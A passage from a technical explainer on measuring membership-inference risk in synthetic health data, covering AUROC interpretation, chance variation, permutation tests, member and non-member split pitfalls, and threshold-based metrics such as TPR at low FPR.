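In the example, the members' ranks are 10, 8, 7, 4.5 and 3, which sum to 32.5. Subtracting 15 gives 17.5, as before. This numerator is the Mann-Whitney U statistic, which statisticians use to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) credits the link between U and AUROC to Hanley and McNeil's 1982 paper in *Radiology*. This link lets an evaluator use the established theory of U to work out how far an AUROC might differ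 from 0.5 by chance.

An AUROC of 0.70 doesn't mean that the attacker identifies 70% of the members, or that a patient with a high score has a 70% chance of being one. Real attackers are rarely handed two records and told that exactly one is a member. The AUROC also averages over all thresholds, including ones so low that the attacker accuses nearly everyone, whereas accuracy and the TPR at a low FPR each describe a particular threshold. (In a record-level AUROC, the pair consists of two generators, one trained with the record and one without it.)

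### Three ways to see why guessing gives 0.5

The most general argument uses pairs. Suppose the scores have nothing to do with membership, so that members and held-out records draw their scores from the same distribution. Swapping the two records in a pair then changes nothing, and the member must have the higher score exactly as often as the held-out record does. If ties happen with probability $t$, each of the two outcomes has probability $(1-t)/2$, and the AUROC is:

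$$\frac{1-t}{2} + \frac{t}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The same result follows from the curve. An attacker who ignores the data and tosses a biased coin that lands on "member" with probability $p$ will, on average, accuse a share $p$ of the members and the same share of the held-out records, so TPR = FPR = $p$. As $p$ goes from 0 to 1, this point moves along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the triangle below the diagonal has an area of 0.5. A single coin with $p$ = 0.3 also gives 0.5 when each member is paired with a held-out record. The member gets "member" and the held-out record gets "non-member" in 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of pairs, and both get the same label in 58%. Ties count as half, so the total is 21% + 29% = 50%.

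A third attacker gives everyone the same score. Every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5, not just 0.5 on average. This is why ties have to count as half. If they counted as losses, this attacker would get 0, and if they counted as wins, it would get 1, even though its scores don't distinguish members from non-members. How ties are counted matters in practice for data such as the UK census records, where many people had tied scores.

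An AUROC of 0.5 doesn't prove that the scores are unrelated to membership. Suppose four members score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, while four held-out records score 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The top two members outscore all four held-out records and the bottom two outscore none, so the member has the higher score in 8 of the 16 pairs and the AUROC is 0.5. Yet an attacker who accused everyone with a score above 0.7 or below 0.25 would make no mistakes. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (2025) notes that the Mann-Whitney test can detect any departure from an AUROC of 0.5, but it can't detect this pattern because the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Such a pattern is probably rare, but it could arise if a generator copied some of its training patients while a privacy filter removed every synthetic record close to the other training patients. A histogram of the two groups' scores would show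 it.

### The share of members makes no difference

Changing the ratio of members to held-out records doesn't change the ROC curve, because the TPR is a share of the members alone and the FPR is a share of the held-out records alone. If the example had ten copies of each held-out record, the members would win 175 of the 250 pairs, and the AUROC would still be 0.70.

In the game that Ward and colleagues use for Gen-LRA, a coin flip decides whether each target is a member, so about half are. Other tests are far less balanced. For *PromptEHR*, Wang and Sun (2022) trained a generator of hospital histories on 39,581 intensive care patients and held out 4,633 for testing. On an attack set made up of both groups, an attacker who called everyone a member would have an AUROC of 0.5 but an accuracy of about 90%, which could be mistaken for a serious breach.

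A random attacker gets an AUROC of 0.5 at any prevalence, which Pilgram and colleagues consider an advantage over the F1 score. To interpret an F1 score, an evaluator must first work out what a naive guess would score at the same prevalence. Prevalence still matters to a real attacker, because when few people in the population are members, even a low false positive rate produces many false accusations for each correct one.

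### Values below 0.5

Evaluators sometimes report an AUROC slightly under 0.5, most commonly because of chance. An attacker who guesses gets 0.5 on average, so about half of their results should be lower. In *Breaking the Quality-Privacy Tradeoff in Tabular Data Generation via In-Context Learning*, Han, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a shadow-model attack five times on each of seven generators, using records of liver patients. The mean AUROC was 0.489 for TVAE and 0.497 for CTGAN, a widely used GAN for tables. The standard deviations across runs were 0.038 and 0.051, so chance could easily explain both means. Han and colleagues also attribute such small shortfalls to the limited sample.

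An AUROC far below 0.5 can come from a reversed score. If an analyst uses the distance to the nearest synthetic record and forgets the minus sign, wins and losses swap while ties stay the same. The AUROC becomes 1 minus the correct value, so the example's 0.70 would become 0.30.

The signal can also be real but have the opposite sign to the one the attacker expected. Suppose a custodian deletes every synthetic record that lies very close to a training record. Members would then have fewer close synthetic neighbours than held-out patients do, and the usual distance score would tend to rank members below those patients. An attacker who knew about the filter could reverse the score, turning an AUROC of 0.30 into 0.70, so in this situation the two values indicate the same amount of leakage about who was in the training data.

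Cheng and Bahmani (2025), in *Membership Inference over Diffusion-models-based Synthetic Tabular Data*, found a signal of this kind when they attacked two diffusion models trained on shopping and credit card records. Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into records step by step. The attack assumes that the model makes smaller errors on its training records than on others. For one of the models, TabSyn, the average error was instead lower on the held-out records at every step they measured. This difference seems to have been of little use, though. One version of the attack used a neural network trained on labelled examples, which could have learned the reversed sign, but its AUROC was still below 0.51.

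An AUROC of 0.5 is the baseline, but the value can go down to 0, where every held-out record outscores every member and an attacker who reversed the score would be right every time. This is why *Evidence-Conditioned Completion and Synthesis of Electronic Health Records* marks the generator with the AUROC closest to 0.5, rather than the lowest, as the best on this test. Ranking the lowest AUROC as best would reward a generator for a reversed signal or for luck.

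It is better to fix the direction of the score in advance than to report whichever is larger, the AUROC or 1 minus the AUROC. Reporting the larger value makes chance results below 0.5 look like leakage. With 100 members and 100 non-members, an attacker who guesses at random would then average about 0.533 instead of 0.5. It is also better to investigate any AUROC that is too far below 0.5 to be due to chance.

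### How far chance can move the result

If the scores are unrelated to membership and there are no ties, the standard error of the AUROC (its typical distance from 0.5) is:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12mn}}$$

This is the square root of the variance that *Stable Feature Selection with Applications to MALDI Imaging Mass Spectrometry Data* (2020) gives for the same statistic in a different field. When the attacker guesses, each of the $mn$ pairs is a coin flip with variance 1/4. If the pairs were independent, 100 records of each kind would give 10,000 coin flips and a standard error of only 0.005.

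But many pairs share a record. A member who outscores one held-out record probably has a high score, and so will probably outscore the next one too. Out of three random scores, any given one is the highest a third of the time. The probability that a member outscores two held-out records is therefore 1/3, when it would be 1/4 for independent flips. The difference, 1/12, is the covariance between two pairs that share a record, and by symmetry it is the same when the shared record is the held-out one. Each pair shares a record with $m+n-2$ others, so the variance of the number of wins is:

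$$mn\left(\frac{1}{4} + \frac{m+n-2}{12}\right) = \frac{mn(m+n+1)}{12}$$

Dividing by $(mn)^2$ and taking the square root gives the formula. With 100 records of each kind, the standard error is 0.041, about eight times as large as the naive figure.

The table applies the formula to two AUROC values that are common for attacks on synthetic data. The last two columns show how many standard errors each value is above 0.5. A random attacker's AUROC falls more than two standard errors above or below 0.5 about 5% of the time.

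| Records of each kind | Standard error | 0.505 | 0.534 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 1.2 | 8.3 |

Stibbe and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.505 for the attack on PromptEHR. Wang and Sun's attack trains a shadow model on the synthetic histories and measures how well this model predicts each real patient's visits. A small neural network then turns the result into a score. If the test used all 39,581 members and 4,633 held-out patients, a guessing attacker's AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.0045, which puts 0.505 about 1.1 standard errors above 0.5. A guessing attacker would do at least this well about 13% of the time. Wang and Sun describe the curve as close to a random guess, which seems right.

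The large number of members did little to reduce the standard error. Even with unlimited members, it can't fall below $1/\sqrt{12n}$, where $n$ is the number of held-out patients. For 4,633 held-out patients, that limit is 0.0042. A custodian who wants a more precise result has to hold out more patients, which leaves fewer for training the generator.

Gen-LRA averaged an AUROC of 0.534 against a GAN called AdsGAN. In a single test with 100 records of each kind, that score could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 of each, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and with 10,000 it would hardly be possible. Averaging over many tests also reduces the effect of chance. The mean of 50 independent tests with 100 records of each kind has a standard error of about 0.006, so 0.534 would be almost six standard errors above 0.5. Even if the difference from 0.5 is real, it is small, because a member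 outscores a held-out record only slightly more often than the reverse.

The formula applies only when the attacker is guessing. It tells an evaluator whether a result is compatible with 0.5, but it doesn't give the uncertainty around a value such as 0.70, because the variance then depends on how the two groups' scores are distributed, as *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* (2017) points out. Hanley and McNeil's approximation for an AUROC of $A$ is:

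$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (m-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{mn}}$$

Here $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. For an AUROC of 0.534 with 1,000 records of each kind, this gives 0.013 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.51 to 0.56. (Knolle and colleagues use this formula for record-level AUROCs, but their printed version has $1-A$ in the denominator of $Q_1$ and leaves out one of the squares. Both look like misprints.)

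Both formulas assume that the records are independent. If an attack set contains 1,000 patients of each kind, with ten similar hospital visits per patient, the formulas give a standard error of about 0.004 for the 10,000 visits of each kind. The true standard error is probably closer to the 0.013 they give for 1,000 records of each kind.

### The permutation test

An evaluator can also measure the effect of luck by keeping the scores fixed, randomly shuffling the "member" and "held-out" labels, and recomputing the AUROC. They repeat this several thousand times and count how often the shuffled AUROC is at least as high as the real one. If this happens in 2% of shuffles, a guessing attacker would do at least as well as the real attack about 2% of the time.

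The method suits the membership game because the custodian assigned the labels at random. If the generator's output doesn't depend on which patients were in training, any other split would have been just as likely to go with these scores. This reasoning holds only if the split was random.

In the ten-record example, there are 252 ways to choose which five records are labelled "member". Of these, 43 (17%) give an AUROC of 0.70 or more. An attack that seems fairly successful on ten patients could therefore be no better than guessing. The standard error formula supports this conclusion. It gives 0.19 for five members and five non-members, so 0.70 is only about one standard error above 0.5.

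Shuffling handles ties correctly, whereas the formula slightly overstates the standard error when many scores are equal. When patients have several records each, the evaluator can also shuffle whole patients, so that all of a patient's records change label together.

Shuffling the membership labels can also correct for trying many attacks. Suppose an evaluator runs 13 attacks and reports the highest AUROC. If the attacks were independent and all scored records at random, the highest of the 13 AUROCs would average about 0.57 with 100 members and 100 non-members. Real attacks overlap, so the true inflation is smaller, but it is hard to calculate. The evaluator can instead recompute all 13 AUROCs after each shuffle, keep the highest, and compare the highest AUROC under the real labels with these shuffled results.

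### Repeating the training and the sampling

The standard error and the permutation test both treat the attack scores as fixed. But the scores would change if the custodian drew another synthetic dataset from the same generator, because each draw is random. They would also change if the custodian retrained the generator, since most neural networks start from random parameters and are trained on the records in random order. Neither kind of variation can be estimated from a single AUROC.

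In their consensus framework, Pilgram and colleagues recommend reporting results for individual synthetic datasets and also across several datasets from the same trained generator. Someone choosing between generators needs the average and standard deviation over several datasets, while a custodian about to publish one file needs the result for that file.

For example, suppose a custodian draws ten synthetic datasets from a generator and attacks each one. Nine have an AUROC of 0.51 and the tenth has 0.58. The average of 0.517 describes the generator fairly well, but if the custodian publishes the tenth dataset, the relevant figure for its patients is 0.58. If the custodian instead publishes the dataset with the lowest AUROC, some of its advantage is likely to be luck and would disappear with a fresh set of held-out patients. If the custodian publishes all ten, the attacker can pool them. Attacks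 tend to get stronger with more synthetic records, so the average over single datasets would probably understate the risk.

Repeated runs can also show that there isn't enough evidence to rank generators by safety, as with the seven that Han and colleagues tested on the liver data. Those generators had mean AUROCs between 0.489 and 0.533, with standard deviations between 0.029 and 0.051 across the five runs. Each run could test at most about 290 patients, because half of the roughly 580 patients in the dataset were used to train the attack. With so few patients, the standard error of AUROC under random guessing is at least 0.034, which would account for most of the spread between runs. By contrast, luck is not a plausible explanation for the attack's mean AUROC of 0.614 (standard deviation 0.029) against a diffusion model called tabDDPM on a dataset of breast tumour measurements.

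The number after a "±" sign can be a standard deviation, which measures how much single runs vary, or a standard error, which measures how precisely the runs estimate the average. With five independent runs, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √5, so a standard deviation of 0.029 gives a standard error of 0.013. This formula understates the uncertainty when the runs share the same patients. Attacking ten synthetic datasets with the same 1,000 members and 1,000 held-out records averages out the randomness in the synthetic data, but the chance assignment of patients to the two groups affects all ten results in the same way.

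## Which records count as members and non-members

A larger attack set reduces chance differences between members and held-out records, but not systematic ones. If a hospital trains its generator on patients admitted through 2019 and uses later patients as non-members, an attacker can get an AUROC of 1 without using the synthetic data, by giving earlier admissions higher scores.

Smaller differences between the groups can also distort the AUROC. If 60% of members are over 65 but only 40% of held-out patients are, an attacker can score everyone over 65 as 1 and everyone else as 0. The member scores higher in 36% of pairs and ties in another 48%, which gives an AUROC of 0.60. A normal attack score can reflect the same difference even if the attacker doesn't use age deliberately. A generator that has memorised nobody will still produce mostly older patients, so older patients will tend to have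 a synthetic record nearby. The AUROC therefore measures leakage only if the two groups differ in nothing but membership.

### What a random split guarantees

A custodian can meet this condition by randomly assigning patients to be members or non-members before training. For any member and non-member, the reverse assignment was then equally likely, so a score computed from the real records alone has an expected AUROC of 0.5. If an attack that uses the synthetic data scores above 0.5 on average, the synthetic data must depend on which patients were in the training set.

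*MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (2026) describes an attack competition held in 2025. The organisers drew training and held-out records from the same public dataset and gave contestants equal numbers of each.

Non-members are best set aside before the generator is trained. If a hospital has already trained its generator on every patient it has, the only real records left are from later patients or other hospitals. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that nobody can evaluate an attack without a proper sample of non-members, but it is concerned with outsiders who want to prove that a company trained on their text. A data custodian, such as the hospital, can retrain the same kind of generator on a random part of the data, use the rest as non-members, and attack the retrained generator instead. Because that generator has fewer training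 records, it will probably leak slightly more than the original.

### Held-out records from another hospital or period

Research on language models gives the clearest evidence of what goes wrong without a random split. Outsiders usually can't randomly split these models' training data, so they have often used text published after training as the non-members. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested eight such datasets and found that "blind" attacks, which don't use the model at all, beat the best published attack on every one. On one set of book excerpts, a classifier that only counted words had an AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.880 for the best attack that used the model.

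Matching the groups afterwards is hard. *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) examined a collection of old books in which members and non-members had similar publication years. A blind classifier still had an AUROC of 0.997, largely because the website hosting the books had changed its template text. Removing the first and last tenth of each book lowered the AUROC to 0.889. Health records have similar problems. US hospitals changed their diagnosis coding system in October 2015, so the codes alone can show whether an admission came before or after that date.

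A difference between the member and non-member populations usually raises the AUROC but can also lower it. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, trained income classifiers on census records and attacked them by treating records with small prediction errors as members. When the training set was mostly men and the held-out set was half women, the attack sometimes did worse than guessing, because women's incomes were easier to predict. Similarly, if the held-out records for a generator come from a hospital that treats mostly routine cases, they may lie closer to the synthetic records than the members do, which would hide real memorisation.

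A custodian can check for a shift by running a blind attack. They train a classifier to tell members from held-out patients using only the real records, then test it on patients it hasn't seen. Das and colleagues trained on 80% of the records, tested on the other 20%, and averaged over repeated splits. Testing on unseen patients is necessary because a flexible classifier can fit chance differences between the members and non-members it was trained on. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 on the unseen patients means the groups differ.

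Subtracting the blind AUROC from the attack's AUROC doesn't give the amount of leakage. If the blind attack gets 0.60 and the real attack gets 0.62, the real attack might be using all of the shift and a little memorisation, or some of the shift and a lot of memorisation. Redoing the split is better. *FiMMIA* (2025), which describes an attack on models that handle text, images and other media, treats the blind result as the minimum a real attack should beat.

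A blind AUROC near 0.5 is reassuring but not conclusive, because a better classifier might find a difference that a simple one missed, as Meeus et al. point out. The groups can also match on average but differ among unusual records. Das et al. found this in a set of captioned images whose creators had tried to match the two groups. At an FPR of 1%, their blind attack identified 8.9% of members, while the best published attack identified 2.5%. Since rare patients are often the most exposed, a custodian should also check them separately.

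Another useful check is to run the same attack on a synthetic dataset from a generator trained on other patients from the members' hospital. This generator was trained without the members' records, so if the members still score higher than the held-out patients, the cause must be a difference between the two groups.

The AUROC of 0.999 in the example with customers and transactions is no evidence that the generator memorised anything, because a blind attack could also separate members from non-members. Every member had 100 transactions and every non-member had one. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a rule based on the number of transactions would be perfectly accurate, and they call the example extreme.

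### Several records from one patient

Hospital datasets often have one row per admission. If the custodian splits the rows at random, a patient with five admissions will probably have some in the training set and some in the held-out set. A held-out admission may then get a high score because it closely resembles the same patient's training admissions. The evaluator counts this as a false positive, even though the patient was in the training data.

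The AUROC usually moves towards 0.5 when some held-out admissions belong to patients who have other admissions in the training data. Suppose an attack has an AUROC of 0.70 against patients who were never in training, but 40% of the held-out admissions belong to patients who were. If the scores of those admissions have the same distribution as the members' scores, the AUROC falls to 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.62.

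Splitting the data by patient solves this by keeping all of a person's rows, in every table, on the same side. Ward and colleagues prove that if no links cross the split, all of a person's records have the same membership status. This makes the label unambiguous, but it also means that a single leaked row reveals that person's membership. A custodian can check the split by confirming that no patient identifier appears on both sides. In data merged from several hospitals, they may first have to work out which identifiers belong to the same person.

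Even with a correct split, a custodian can make the opposite mistake when fitting an attack that learns from labelled examples. If some of a patient's admissions are used to fit the attack and others to test it, the attack can learn the patient's label from the first set and apply it to the second, which raises the AUROC. Das and colleagues checked for a similar problem with their book excerpts. When they kept each author's books entirely in either the fitting data or the test data, the blind AUROC fell from 0.914 to 0.803. Each patient's admissions therefore need to be kept together in the same way when fitting an attack, including a blind one.

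### Duplicates and near-duplicates

Different patients can also have identical or nearly identical records, especially when a dataset has only a few broad categories. A held-out patient whose record matches a member's gets the same score, and such ties pull the AUROC towards 0.5. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) gives similarity between members and non-members as one possible reason attacks on those models do poorly.

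Deleting held-out records that resemble training records can raise the AUROC by creating a shift between members and non-members. Meeus and colleagues measured this effect on text from a randomly split collection. Before any deletion, blind AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.55. When every non-member that shared more than 20% of its seven-word sequences with the training data was removed, the blind AUROC rose to 0.78 for biomedical papers and 0.86 for computer code. With a milder filter, it was 0.51 for the papers and 0.68 for the code.

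Suppose 70% of members and 70% of held-out patients have common records. The custodian then deletes held-out patients who closely match a member. Most of those deleted have common records, so only 25% of the remaining held-out patients have common records. An attacker who gives common records a score of 1 and unusual ones a score of 0 would have an AUROC of about 0.73. The nearest-distance score also tends to favour common records, so its AUROC would rise too, even if the generator had memorised nothing.

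How to handle duplicates depends on where they come from. If the hospital entered the same admission twice by mistake, it should delete the extra copy before the split. If two different people happen to have the same record, both should stay, because a real attacker couldn't tell them apart either. Running the blind attack before and after any filtering will show whether the filter has created a shift. Repeated copies within the training data, by contrast, can make the generator more likely to memorise a record, and the resulting rise in AUROC is real leakage.

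### Held-out records used twice

Some attacks need real non-members before they can score any records. If the evaluator fits such an attack on the same labelled records later used to test it, including the held-out non-members, the attack can memorize the labels. The AUROC could then approach 1 even if the synthetic data contain no information about membership.

Han and colleagues avoided fitting and testing the attack on the same records by dividing each dataset into two pools. They used the first pool to train shadow generators on 100 random splits and to fit the attack, and the second to train the target generator and test the attack. An evaluator can detect reuse by shuffling the membership labels, fitting the attack to the shuffled labels, and testing it against them. If the average AUROC over many shuffles is above 0.5, the attack is being tested on information it learned during fitting.

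Using held-out records as reference data also raises the AUROC. For example, the score may be the distance to the nearest reference record minus the distance to the nearest synthetic record. If both distances are 2 for every patient, everyone scores 0. But if the reference data also includes the held-out records, each of those is at distance 0 from itself and scores −2, while the members still score 0. The AUROC is then 1, even though the generator has memorised nothing. If the reference data included the training records instead, the members would score −2 and the AUROC would be 0. The decoy dataset reveals both mistakes, because the AUROC stays far from 0.5 even when the synthetic data comes from an unrelated generator.

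A subtler problem arises in data preparation if the analyst builds the list of diagnosis codes from the training records and labels any other code "unknown". Only held-out patients can then have an unknown code, which marks them as non-members. *Synth-MIA* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a software library for running these attacks, instead derives its encoding rules only from the synthetic or reference data.

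Keeping the training, held-out and reference records separate leaves fewer records for training. Ward and his co-authors doubt that practitioners would give up half or two-thirds of their data for a privacy test. Their benchmark trained each generator on 80% of the records and divided the rest equally between held-out and reference data. With this split, a hospital with 10,000 patients would have 8,000 records for training, 1,000 held-out records and 1,000 reference records. That is enough to detect a moderate leak, but not a very small one.

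### Which population the targets come from

A random split makes the AUROC interpretable but limits what it can measure. Every target comes from the same population as the training data, so if the generator was trained on patients with HIV, everyone in the attack set has HIV.

Pilgram and colleagues set out two scenarios for such a dataset. In scenario A, the attacker's targets are young people with HIV in Ottawa, so membership doesn't reveal their HIV status. In scenario B, the targets are young people in Ottawa in general, and membership does reveal it. The authors object that published metrics "operationalize scenario A while telling the narrative of scenario B". The 2022 paper by El Emam and colleagues is an example, because its HIV story fits scenario B while its test assumes targets from the study's own population. (El Emam is also the senior author of the consensus paper.)

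The two scenarios can give very different results. Suppose a city has 100,000 young people, 500 of whom have HIV, and a hospital trains a generator on 250 of those 500. The attacker knows each target's age, sex and postcode, and scores the target by how closely these match the synthetic patients. Suppose the AUROC is 0.52 when the non-members are the other 250 people with HIV, as in scenario A, and 0.75 when they are people without HIV. In scenario B, almost all non-members are HIV-negative, so the AUROC is about 0.75.

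In scenario B, the 250 people with HIV who were not in the training data score almost as high as the members, so an attacker would suspect them almost as often. Most of the 0.75 therefore comes from what the synthetic data reveal about people with HIV in general, rather than from members having taken part in the study. It is more informative to report the comparison of members with other people with HIV separately from the comparison of members with people without it.

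The consensus panel recommends (R4) that custodians evaluate membership disclosure only when the assumptions of current metrics hold, meaning that "the adversary would learn something new" about targets from the same population as the training data. The 13 panellists gave the recommendation a median rating of 4 out of 5, with an interquartile range of 0.

In practice, R4 requires a custodian to decide who the attacker is, where their targets come from and what membership would add to what they already know. The usual test is appropriate if an employer knows that a worker has HIV and wants to find out whether they joined a particular drug trial, but not if the employer doesn't know the diagnosis. R4 offers no replacement for that second case, and Pilgram and colleagues list the lack of suitable metrics as a problem for future research.

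Taken literally, R4 would also rule out the usual test whenever membership reveals nothing new. That seems too strict, because a random split can still show that a generator memorises its training records, which helps when choosing between generators. But a custodian shouldn't present the result as the risk that an attacker will discover someone's diagnosis.

### When a shifted test is useful

Humphries and colleagues argue that splitting records at random into members and non-members can make attacks look too weak, because in practice the two groups often differ. They tested this with heart patients from four institutions, training a diagnostic classifier on patients from one and using patients from the other three as non-members. The attack was more successful than when they mixed all the patients, split them at random and retrained the classifier. The attack also improved, though by less,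 when the members came from one Texas health region and the non-members from the rest of the state.

These results matter for a real attacker, who doesn't care whether a correct guess comes from memorisation or from a difference between hospitals. But the results don't measure how much a patient's own record adds to the risk. In another experiment, Humphries and colleagues sorted census records into two clusters of similar people and used one for training and the other as non-members. They trained the classifier with differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can change the result. At ε = 1, one person's record can raise the TPR above the FPR by at most about 0.46, but the attacks came close to the maximum difference of 1. Most of that success must have come from the other records in the cluster, so leaving one person out would have done little to protect them.

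Humphries and colleagues also propose a version of the game that allows a shift between members and non-members without giving blind attackers an advantage. The custodian picks one of several hospitals at random, trains on its patients and keeps the choice secret. With two hospitals, if a blind score has an AUROC of 0.60 when the first supplies the members, it has an AUROC of 0.40 when the second does, so its average is 0.50. Any average advantage must therefore come from the model. This version suits a release that hides its source, but many synthetic datasets name the hospital they came from.

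A shifted test is therefore worth reporting if the custodian labels it as one and includes the blind and random-split results alongside it. For example, a report might give an AUROC of 0.71 for members from one hospital against patients from another, 0.70 for a blind attack on the same groups, and 0.51 for a random split within the first hospital. These results would show that the attacker can often tell which hospital a patient attended, but that this attack did little better than chance at identifying which of the first hospital's patients were in the training data.

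## Accuracy, TPR, FPR and F1: measures that need a threshold

The AUROC summarises the attacker's scores across every threshold. Many papers on synthetic health data instead report accuracy or F1, which describe the attacker's yes-or-no answers at a single threshold. Even with a fair attack set, the same scores can then look harmless or alarming, depending on the threshold chosen.

### Counting the attacker's answers

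In the earlier ten-record example, an attacker with a threshold of 0.55 accuses the members who scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and the held-out record that scored 0.8. A confusion table sorts the ten answers into four kinds:

| | Attacker says "member" | Attacker says "non-member" |
|---|---|---|
| Five members | 3 true positives | 2 false negatives |
| Five held-out records | 1 false positive | 4 true negatives |

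The TPR is 3/5 = 0.6 and the FPR is 1/5 = 0.2. The other common measures use the same four counts:

- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct: 7/10 = 0.70.
- Precision is the share of accused records that really are members: 3/4 = 0.75.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the TPR, which papers call recall when they discuss F1: 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 + 0.6) = 0.67.
- Membership advantage is the TPR minus the FPR: 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

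The last measure comes from *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017). It is 0 for an attacker who guesses and 1 for one who is always right. The paper proves that if a training algorithm satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε, no attacker's advantage can exceed $e^\varepsilon - 1$. This limit is 0.105 at ε = 0.1, but above ε = 0.69 it exceeds 1, the highest possible advantage, and so has no effect. (The limit of 0.46 at ε = 1 mentioned earlier comes from a tighter bound, $(e^\varepsilon-1)/(e^\varepsilon+1)$.) *MACE* (2020) extends the idea to generative models and shows that the best possible attacker's advantage is the average of all the records' individual risks, so a few records can be at high risk even when the advantage is low.

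### Accuracy and AUROC for a yes/no attack

On a balanced attack set, half the records are members, whom the attacker gets right at a rate of TPR. The other half are held-out records, whom the attacker gets right at a rate of 1 − FPR. Accuracy is the average of the two:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{\text{TPR} + (1-\text{FPR})}{2} = \frac{1 + \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{2}$$

In the example this is (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.70. When the attack set isn't balanced, the same formula gives "balanced accuracy", which is 0.5 for any attacker who guesses.

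If the attack answers only yes or no, this number is also its AUROC, which is calculated over all pairs of one member and one held-out record. The attack flags only the member in 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of pairs. It gives both records the same answer in 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44% of pairs, and these ties count as half. The AUROC is therefore 48% + 22% = 70%.

Accuracy and AUROC usually differ when the attack has graded scores, because a threshold ignores how the records on each side of it are ranked. The full scores in the example also have an AUROC of 0.70, but this is a coincidence. A threshold of 0.35 gives a TPR of 0.8, an FPR of 0.6 and an accuracy of only 0.60. In a more typical case, the scores of members and non-members might follow two bell curves of equal width, shifted so that the AUROC is 0.60. The best possible threshold then gives an accuracy of 0.57. An accuracy of 0.57 in one paper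 and an AUROC of 0.60 in another could therefore describe equally successful attacks.

### Where evaluators put the threshold

A badly chosen threshold can hide a signal. Suppose there are equal numbers of members and held-out records, and the nearest synthetic record differs in three fields for every member and in four for every held-out record. The scores separate the two groups perfectly, so the AUROC is 1. But if the attacker labels a record as a member only when a synthetic record differs from it in at most two fields, no record is labelled a member. If the limit is five fields, every record is. The accuracy is 0.5 in both cases.

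This can happen with a fixed distance rule, which is common in tests of health data. El Emam and colleagues counted a patient as a match if some synthetic record differed from theirs in at most five fields. One of their datasets, on COVID-19 cases in Ontario, has only six fields, so a patient matches if they share even one field, such as sex, with any of thousands of synthetic records. Nearly every patient does, so this rule could hardly have detected a leak even if the generator had copied its training data.

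A median split avoids this by setting the threshold from the data. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Reproducible Research in Synthetic EHR Generation*, present a toolkit for comparing generators of patients' diagnosis histories. Its attack set has equal numbers of members and held-out patients, and the attacker labels a patient as a member if the nearest synthetic record is closer than the median distance. If there are no ties, the attacker labels as many patients as there are members. The number of false positives then equals the number of missed members, so precision, TPR, accuracy and F1 are all equal, and they are 0.5 for an attacker who guesses.

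For the five generators in the toolkit, accuracy was between 0.493 and 0.529 and F1 between 0.493 and 0.516. The two measures differ for some generators, probably because of ties. Distances between code histories are whole numbers, so several patients can lie exactly at the median, and the attacker doesn't accuse them. CorGAN's accuracy of 0.527 and F1 of 0.493 would fit an attacker who accused about 43% of the patients.

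A drawback of the median split is that it forces the attacker to label half of the attack set as members. An attacker who is certain about a few patients but has no idea about the rest must also guess that hundreds of others are members, which dilutes the good predictions.

In *Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data*, Mendelevitch and Lesh (2021) widen the matching distance until the attacker identifies at least half the members (TPR ≥ 0.5), then report the precision at that distance. This precision is also an average over a large part of the attack set.

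If the evaluator tries every threshold on a set of records and reports the highest accuracy on that same set, some of that accuracy is luck. With 100 members and 100 held-out records, an attacker with random scores would average an accuracy of about 0.54 this way. The evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing the threshold on one set of records and measuring accuracy on another.

The remaining option is to choose an FPR, such as 0.1%, and set the threshold so that the attacker wrongly labels only that share of non-members as members. An evaluator can read this threshold off the held-out scores. A real attacker has to estimate it from reference data or shadow models, and may get it wrong. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested this with attacks on classifiers in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. When they took the thresholds from shadow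 models instead of the target's labelled data, the actual FPR differed from the chosen one, and precision often fell from nearly perfect to much lower.

### The case for a low false positive rate

In *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2020) criticized papers for reporting accuracy, precision and recall for members but not the false positive rate (FPR). They found that this rate was high. Most people an attacker might ask about are not members, so a high FPR means that many of them would be wrongly identified as members.

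*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) proposes reporting the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. At an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR of an attacker who guesses at random is also 0.1%.

"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" illustrates the problem with accuracy using two imaginary attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses about the rest. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about everyone. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but only attack A lets anyone draw a confident conclusion about a person.

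The paper also gives a real example, in which the attacker tries to tell which photographs an image classifier was trained on. The attack treats a low loss as a sign of membership, and its accuracy was 60%. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it was most confident of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, which it labeled non-members, it was always right. Nearly all its success came from identifying non-members, and at an FPR of 0.1% it identified no members.

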